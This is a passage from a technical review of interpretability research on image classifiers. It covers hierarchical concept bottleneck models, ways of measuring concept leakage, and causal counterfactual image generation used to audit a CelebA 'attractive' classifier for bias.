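| Middle | cat, tiger | animal, vertebrate, feline |
| Middle | dog, cat | animal, vertebrate, domesticated |
| Specific | dog | animal, vertebrate, domesticated, barks |
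| Specific | cat | animal, vertebrate, domesticated, feline |
| Specific | tiger | animal, vertebrate, feline, striped |

A row must also contain every class that has its attributes. Dog and tiger do not form a row by themselves, because the attributes they share also apply to cats. A complete lattice has one more entry at the bottom, with every attribute and no classes. For AwA2, the lattice has 64,315 entries on 26 levels and takes 37 seconds to build.

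To match lattice levels to the network, Balasubramanian's group clusters the features from each block of layers and counts how many classes an average cluster mixes together. This number falls from many in early blocks to few in later ones. Each chosen block then learns the attributes from a lattice level whose groups contain about that many classes, along with a classifier that predicts the group of classes. For example, an early block might use "whiskers" and "fur" to rule out tortoises and whales, leaving cats, dogs, lions and tigers, and a later block might use "domesticated" to narrow these to cats and dogs. The network multiplies each class score by the previous classifier's output for that class, which makes it hard for a class to return once an earlier block has ruled it out.

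On ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the FoCA CBM reached 91.88% accuracy, compared with 88.27% for a standard CBM. On AwA2 it reached 92.13%, above the standard CBM's 90.36% but below the 93.11% of concept embedding models, which represent each concept with a vector instead of a single number. On CIFAR-100 it reached 79.47%, compared with the standard CBM's 76.63%, but a simpler version that stacked the same attribute sets at the end of the network reached 82.41%. Placing attributes at different depths therefore does not always improve accuracy, although the full model beat the simpler version by 3.5 to 3.9 points on the other two datasets.

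Much of the gain on ImageNet100 seems to come from narrowing down the classes in stages. Without the multiplication step, accuracy fell from 91.92% to 88.19%, about the level of the standard CBM. The main models have only two attribute layers, and the best ImageNet100 version placed them after the third and fourth of the network's four blocks, so even the "early" attributes come fairly late in the network.

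The hierarchy lets a person correct the network at more than one level. If the network mistakes a dog for an elephant, a general attribute is probably wrong, whereas mistaking a dog for a cat calls for a more specific correction. Balasubramanian's team looked for the layer at which the correct class dropped out of the predicted group of classes, then corrected randomly chosen attributes there. In all four sets of misclassified ImageNet100 photos, this fixed more errors than correcting attributes at the last layer. However, finding that layer requires the correct class, which a person checking a new photo may not know.

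### Concept leakage and the 1% test

Concept leakage means that concept values carry information about the class beyond what the named concepts mean. Suppose a network gives "whiskers" a value of 0.83 for cats and 0.86 for tigers. Both values say that the animal has whiskers, but the class predictor can use the difference to tell the two apart. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, calls this task leakage and defines it as

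*I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) > *I*(*C*; *Y*)

where *C* is the concept's true label, *Ĉ* the network's representation of it and *Y* the class. *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. In inter-concept leakage, the extra information is about a different concept.

Vemuri and colleagues tested for leakage by switching off a random 1% of the attributes and measuring how much accuracy fell. They compared the lattice with a hierarchy that GPT-4 wrote for the same attributes.

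| Hierarchy | ImageNet100 | AwA2 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice | 91.88% → 60.57% | 92.13% → 91.51% | 79.47% → 51.06% |
| GPT-4 | 91.47% → 89.20% | 92.67% → 92.30% | 80.35% → 76.16% |

They read a large fall as a sign of little leakage. If a model relies on the named attributes, removing some of them should lower its performance. If its performance barely changes, the model must be getting information about the class in some other way. By this reading, the GPT-4 version leaks and the lattice version does not.

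But a large fall in accuracy could equally show fragility. One per cent of ImageNet100's 700 attributes is seven, and a model that loses a third of its accuracy over seven attributes could also fail when it misjudges a few by itself. A model whose accuracy holds up may have several attributes that point to the same class. The AwA2 result doesn't help to decide between the readings, because 1% of its 85 attributes is less than one. If we applied the group's reading anyway, it would imply that the lattice model leaks on AwA2.

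The 31-point fall in accuracy on ImageNet100 is puzzling. A class there has about 18 of the 700 attributes, so a random seven would include one of them for only about one photo in six on average. The draw may have included a very common attribute, such as "animal". Otherwise, the model must have relied on its values for attributes absent from the photo, which would be leakage if small differences among those values helped to identify the class. The meaning of "off" also matters because, by the paper's formulas, the class predictor receives raw scores on which zero means "undecided", so setting an absent attribute to zero would make it look half present.

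Another of the group's experiments suggests that the lattice model may leak. The main models learn attributes and classes jointly. When the group trained the two parts independently, accuracy on ImageNet100 dropped from 91.88% to 77.54%. In that setup, the class predictor learned from true attribute labels, so it had no leaked information to use. Vemuri and colleagues blame the drop on errors that build up from layer to layer and the loss of coordination between the stages. Both causes are plausible, but leakage in the jointly trained model would also produce such a drop.

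Other measures of leakage also miss some cases. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as accuracy above the best that is possible from the true concepts. If the concepts are labelled by class and no two classes share the same list of attributes, this measure would find no leakage, because the correct list already identifies the class. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) estimates how much more each predicted concept reveals about the class than its true value does. One model scored almost zero (0.0017) because it predicts the class from the image and not from its concepts. The standard CBM scored 0.052 and the concept embedding model 0.098. The higher score for concept embeddings agrees with *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which describes them as prone to amplifying leakage. It is also a reason not to judge the AwA2 comparison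 by accuracy alone.

Other researchers treat both leakage and fragility as common problems. Sinha and Zhang (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, compare ten designs on six criteria, including leakage and robustness, and find none that meets them all. They describe attacks that change a model's concepts but not its predicted class, so the explanation becomes wrong with no visible error. They also cite experiments in which CBMs still gave values for concepts after researchers masked the relevant part of the photo. Correcting some concepts easily fixes a wrong prediction, while correcting others has no effect.

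Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some leakage is benign if the model still responds properly to corrections. Concept lists are usually incomplete, and a model without "scales" on its list may need extra information to recognise reptiles. By his standard, a more informative test would use both correct and wrong attribute values, as *Concept Labels Are Not Enough* does. The FoCA intervention results cover only corrections, but they are more useful than the 1% test for judging whether corrections work.

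### Adding classes and concepts over time

Both models assume a fixed list of classes and concepts. Agrawal, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Walking the Web of Concept-Class Relationships in Incrementally Trained Interpretable Models*, studied what happens when the list grows, for example when a model trained on cats must learn golden retrievers, which share the concept "four legs" but add "golden fur". Their method, MuCIL, turns each concept's name into a vector and combines it with the photo to produce a new vector for that concept. It also turns each class name into a vector and chooses the class whose vector best matches the concept vectors taken together, so new classes and concepts require no new parameters. After learning ImageNet-100 in ten stages, with 500 stored examples from earlier stages, MuCIL had an average accuracy of 79%, against 21% for the best earlier concept-based method.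 With 5,000 stored examples, the figures were 80% and 58%. MuCIL's class prediction does not use the values that indicate whether a concept is present, so Agrawal and colleagues had to train a separate classifier on those values to test interventions.

None of the three papers, including their appendices, reports a study with human users. The FoCA paper supports its claim of better interpretability partly by measuring how cleanly the network's features separate into classes, which does not test whether anyone understands an explanation. The papers also do not test whether people can follow a rule such as "grey or olive, but not both" more easily than a list of weights, or whether they can tell which level of a hierarchy to correct.

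## Counterfactual images as a test of a classifier

An explanation can point to an attribute that accompanies an outcome without causing it. In *Toward Explainable Deep Learning*, Balasubramanian gives the example of a network that estimates a patient's risk of serious heart trouble. Patients with hypertension may be at higher risk even if hypertension is not the cause, and he argues that people need to know the cause before they can act on an explanation. If some third condition caused both the hypertension and the cardiac events, lowering a patient's blood pressure would not help. The example is best read as hypothetical, since doctors do regard hypertension as a cause of heart disease. In his Banff slides, Balasubramanian calls the effect of an input on a network's output "inherently a causal question".

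A network may lower its risk score for heart disease when somebody edits the blood pressure entry, whether or not lower blood pressure protects the heart. The methods Balasubramanian's group uses to explain a trained network identify what changes the network's output, so a doctor cannot learn from them what to treat.

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, presented the group's first method of this kind. They treat the network as a structural causal model (SCM), which is a graph of which variables cause which, with an equation for each variable. Here the graph is the network's wiring and the equations are the arithmetic in its layers. The average causal effect of setting input *x*ᵢ to the value α is

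E[*y* | do(*x*ᵢ = α)] − baseline

where *y* is the output and "do" means that someone sets the input to α, as opposed to finding it there. E is the average over the values that the other inputs take in the data, and the baseline is the same average taken across the whole range of *x*ᵢ. For a blood pressure of 160, this amounts to giving every patient that value, averaging the predicted risks and subtracting the baseline. The result describes an intervention on average. It doesn't say what the network would have predicted for one particular patient if only that patient's blood pressure had been different. The method also assumes that no input causes another, which is reasonable for neighbouring pixels but not for attributes such as age and hair colour.

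### Two meanings of "counterfactual"

A question about one particular case calls for a counterfactual, a word that researchers use in two senses. In a 2017 article, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell used it for the smallest change to an input that changes a classifier's prediction. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) follows this usage, so any image that changes the classification is a counterfactual, and images closer to the original are better. For the computer scientist Judea Pearl, a counterfactual is what the image would have been if one attribute had been different, whether or not the prediction changes.

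In *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020) present ImageCFGen, a method of generating images that are counterfactual in Pearl's sense. To test whether a face's skin tone or hair colour affects a classifier's prediction, they change that attribute and keep the rest. The smallest change that flips a prediction would not serve this purpose, because it ignores how attributes affect one another and a person may not be able to see what it altered. Goldwasser and Hooker (2025) note in *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* that standard searches for such changes tend to produce adversarial examples, in which imperceptible edits to the pixels cause a large change in the prediction.

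Dash and colleagues raise a related objection to occlusion, which covers part of a photo and records how the prediction changes. Like a saliency map, occlusion can show that the hair region matters, but it can't show how the prediction would change if the hair were blond. It also can't isolate the effect of age, because no patch of a photo corresponds to age. Comparing real photos of pale and dark-skinned people doesn't isolate skin tone either, because the two groups may differ in other ways. An ordinary image generator can produce faces with a chosen skin tone, but they will be the faces of different people.

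### How ImageCFGen edits a photo

ImageCFGen combines a structural causal model (SCM) of the attributes with an encoder and a generator. Suppose we want to know how a young person's photo would have looked if the person had been older, and the causal graph has an arrow from "young" to "gray hair". ImageCFGen follows Pearl's three steps to generate the counterfactual image.

1. Abduction: the encoder *E* turns the photo *x* and its attributes *a* into a hidden code, *z* = *E*(*x*, *a*). The code should hold whatever the attributes leave out, such as the pose and the background. The SCM also yields a noise term ε for each attribute, which stands for everything else that influenced it.
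2. Action: the user sets "young" to 0. Any arrows leading into "young" are ignored, so its own causes stay as they were.
3. Prediction: the SCM recomputes whatever "young" causes. The equation gray hair = *g*(young, ε), with the same ε as before, may now turn the hair gray. The generator *G* then draws the new photo from the old code and the new attributes *a*′, so the counterfactual is *G*(*z*, *a*′).

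Influence runs only along the graph's arrows, so setting "gray hair" to 1 would leave "young" unchanged. An editing tool without the graph might age the face but leave the hair brown. A test with that image would miss any effect of age that comes through hair colour.

The encoder and generator do not reproduce photos perfectly, so Dash and colleagues compare each counterfactual with the reconstruction *G*(*z*, *a*) instead of the original photo. Otherwise, details lost in the reconstruction might change the classifier's output.

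Nobody can check a counterfactual face against the truth, so the group first tested ImageCFGen on Morpho-MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which stroke thickness affects brightness ("intensity") by a known rule. They could measure both in the finished image with a formula. DeepSCM, an earlier method with a different type of generator, had a lower median error than ImageCFGen on thickness (0.253 against 0.408) but a higher one on intensity (12.52 against 10.74). Dash and colleagues call the two methods comparable, although ImageCFGen's error on thickness is about 60% larger.

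On faces, they judged by eye that ImageCFGen did better than their own version of DeepSCM, which only partly changed hair and skin colour and failed to add a fringe. They also showed people ten pairs of images, each a reconstruction and a counterfactual, and asked which image in each pair was edited. The 66 responses averaged 5.15 correct answers, about what guessing would give. The edited faces therefore look no less natural than the reconstructions, but this doesn't show that only the requested attribute changed.

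### Auditing a classifier of "attractive" faces

CelebA contains about 200,000 photos of celebrities, each labelled for 40 attributes, including "attractive". The group trained a classifier to predict that label and used ImageCFGen to find out which attributes affected its predictions.

For a single photo, the importance of attribute *a*ᵢ is

*y*(*a*ᵢ ← 1) − *y*(*a*ᵢ ← 0)

which is the classifier's output with the attribute present minus its output with the attribute absent. If a face scores 0.7 with pale skin and 0.5 without, pale skin has an importance of 0.2 for that face. Averaged over many photos, pale skin raised the "attractive" score most and baldness lowered it most. Concept intervention requires a model with concepts inside it, whereas this test edits the photo and so works with any image classifier.

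To measure bias, Dash and colleagues look at the labels the classifier assigns. Let *y*ᵣ be its label for the reconstruction and *y*꜀ its label for the counterfactual, with 1 for "attractive" and 0 for "not attractive". Then

bias = P(*y*ᵣ = 0, *y*꜀ = 1) − P(*y*ᵣ = 1, *y*꜀ = 0)

The measure runs from −1, if the edit always turns "attractive" into "not attractive", to 1, if it always does the reverse. Giving the faces black hair and pale skin flipped 18.0% of the labels, and 93.7% of those flips were to "attractive". The bias is therefore 0.180 × (0.937 − 0.063), or about 0.16. Black hair alone gave a bias of only 0.018, so most of the effect comes from skin tone. Pale skin with brown hair gave 0.164, and with blond hair 0.073. The group treats anything above 0.05 as significant.

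As a control, they made photos brighter without changing any attribute. This flipped even more labels, 19.2%, but almost equally in both directions, so the bias was −0.001. Brightness alone is therefore unlikely to explain the result for pale skin.

The control also shows a weakness of the measure. Dash and colleagues offer a proof that a classifier with zero bias is counterfactually fair, meaning that changing a sensitive attribute would not change its output for anyone. The proof holds only for a single photo. Over many photos, flips in opposite directions cancel out, so a classifier could have zero bias even if its output changed for one person in five. Anyone using the measure should also report the share of flipped labels.

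The group then retrained the classifier with a penalty on the squared difference between its raw scores for a reconstruction and for the counterfactual. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy fell only slightly, from 82.6% to 82.3%. However, ImageCFGen supplied the images for both the penalty and the test, so although the classifier learned to ignore pale skin in those images, it may still respond to skin tone in real photos.

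In a separate analysis, the group used a graph in which "young" affects gray hair, receding hairlines and eyeglasses. Making people older gave a bias of −0.136 and making them younger gave 0.087, so the classifier was biased towards youth in both cases.

### When attributes occur together

A generator learns attributes from photos, where some attributes tend to occur together. For example, only about 4% of the men in CelebA have blond hair. A generator trained on these photos may therefore make a man's face more feminine when it should only make his hair blond, and an audit would then measure the combined effect of hair colour and sex.

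Such links often result from confounding, in which one variable influences two others that need not affect each other. *Counterfactual Generation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of where people live, which may be linked to both their race and their education. A network that predicts salaries could then pick up a connection between race and education that doesn't come from either one causing the other. For attributes that don't cause one another, the paper measures confounding as twice their mutual information, the quantity also used to define concept leakage.

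Their method, CONIC, generates images with combinations of features that the data lack. For example, if nearly all the 7s in a set of coloured digits are red and few other digits are, it generates 7s in other colours and other digits in red.

1. CONIC collects the few 7s of other colours and the many red 7s.
2. It trains a CycleGAN, a pair of generators that translate between two sets of images, to turn the first set into the second and back. A penalty applies if the round trip does not return the original image.
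3. Two further networks, trained in advance, compare each image with its translation. One penalises the generators if the colour has not changed, and the other if the digit has.
4. CONIC then applies the learned colour change to other digits, which produces red 3s and red 5s.

Adding counterfactual images to the training data weakens the link between colour and digit, so a classifier is less likely to use colour as a shortcut. On CelebA, Reddy and colleagues generated 10,000 images of blond men and trained a hair-colour classifier with them. It correctly classified 79.56% of real blond men, compared with 70.64% after ordinary training. This shows that the images were useful for training, but not that each one is the correct counterfactual, and the group acknowledges that their quality could improve.

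The gain was smaller in a follow-up paper, *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding* (Reddy, Bachu and colleagues, 2023). On a different selection of CelebA photos, ordinary training already reached 91.21%. Adding counterfactuals from a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, raised this to 94.73%. But repeating real photos with the rarer attribute combinations gave 92.61%, and augmentation with a plain CycleGAN gave 90.52%, slightly below ordinary training. The paper's theoretical contribution is that changing only the attribute that determines the label is enough to break its links with the others, so a method need not model every attribute in the image.

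Correlated attributes remain a problem for newer generators. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) describes a method that leaves a woman's face largely unchanged when used to add a beard, because CelebA has so few examples of bearded women. This avoids the unnatural pasted-on beards of an earlier method, but an auditor could mistake the missing edit for evidence that the classifier ignores beards. *Debiased Counterfactual Generation via Flow Matching from Observations* (2026) reports more progress. Its method was trained on about 20,000 CelebA photos selected to link sex and hair colour strongly, yet it could still change hair colour while preserving much of the rest of the image.

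### What the user has to assume

Dash and colleagues describe ImageCFGen as an early prototype that is "not suitable for deployment" because it relies on accurate knowledge of the causal graph and its generator may fail in unknown ways.

For some attributes, people cannot agree on a causal graph. The group did not generate counterfactuals for "male" because views about gender are so inconsistent that any graph might introduce bias. They criticise an earlier graph with arrows from gender to smiling and narrow eyes. In their own main audit, they assume that hair colour, skin tone and fringes do not affect one another. If a graph leaves out an arrow, the audit misses the effects that run along it, and the resulting images may not reveal the omission.

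In *Leveraging Foundation Models for Causal Generative Modeling*, Komanduri and Wu (2026) use a vision-language model to propose both the attributes and the causal graph for each photo, so the user does not have to draw the graph. They build on earlier work with language models, including a 2023 workshop paper that Balasubramanian co-authored. In a test on 150 images, their method achieved more of the requested changes than two standard editing methods and altered the images less. However, Komanduri and Wu claim only that the graphs are plausible. A vision-language model also judged the edits against the changes proposed in the first stage, so a graph with a wrong arrow could pass the test.

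Even when the graph is correct, ImageCFGen has to estimate the equations from data, and more than one set of equations can fit. Suppose that 10% of young people and 40% of older people have gray hair, and that the noise term ε is a random number between 0 and 1. In one model, hair is gray when ε is below 0.1 for young people and below 0.4 for older people. In another, it is gray when ε is below 0.1 for young people and above 0.6 for older people. Both models fit the percentages exactly. But if a young person has gray hair, their hair would also be gray at an older age under the first model, and would not be under the second. Dash and colleagues acknowledge this problem and assume that the true equations belong to a family in which the data determine a single answer.

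Vishnubhatla, Ma and colleagues explain in *Inversion-Free High-Dimensional Counterfactual Inference* (2026) that researchers can rule out such ambiguity for single numbers by assuming that each variable always rises, or always falls, with its noise term. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues have since proved a counterpart for whole images. Their result applies only to generators trained under a special condition, which widely used pretrained generators do not meet, and it still requires the graph to be known.

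ImageCFGen also needs attribute labels for its training photos. *Counterfactual Marginalisation* (2026) uses counterfactual images to test whether irrelevant variables affect a model, and it works with a generator that can predict missing labels.

Modern generators produce much more realistic faces than those of 2020, but they can still change a photo too much or too little. Vishnubhatla and colleagues compared two ways of editing CelebA photos with the same pretrained generator, Stable Diffusion 3. One converts the photo into noise and regenerates it with new attributes, much as ImageCFGen encodes and regenerates a photo. The other moves the photo directly towards the new attributes. In the table, "change made" is a score from 0 to 1 for how reliably a separate classifier detects the requested attribute value. "Distance" measures how different the result looks from the original photo, so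 lower values mean more of it was preserved.

| Attribute changed | Change made, through noise | Change made, direct | Distance, through noise | Distance, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.856 | 0.866 | 0.369 | 0.078 |
| Male | 0.937 | 0.927 | 0.464 | 0.124 |
| No beard | 0.522 | 0.215 | 0.351 | 0.055 |
| Bald | 0.405 | 0.039 | 0.397 | 0.049 |

For age and sex, the direct method makes the change about as reliably and preserves far more of the photo. For baldness, its distance is low only because it barely edited the photo. An auditor using those images would be comparing nearly identical faces and might wrongly conclude that baldness has no effect on the classifier.

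Even the two scores together can miss a failure. Vishnubhatla and colleagues also trained a smaller generator from scratch, and for many requests it produced much the same face whoever was in the original photo. These faces had the requested attribute and were about as far from the original as a genuine counterfactual, so the change of person did not show up in either score.
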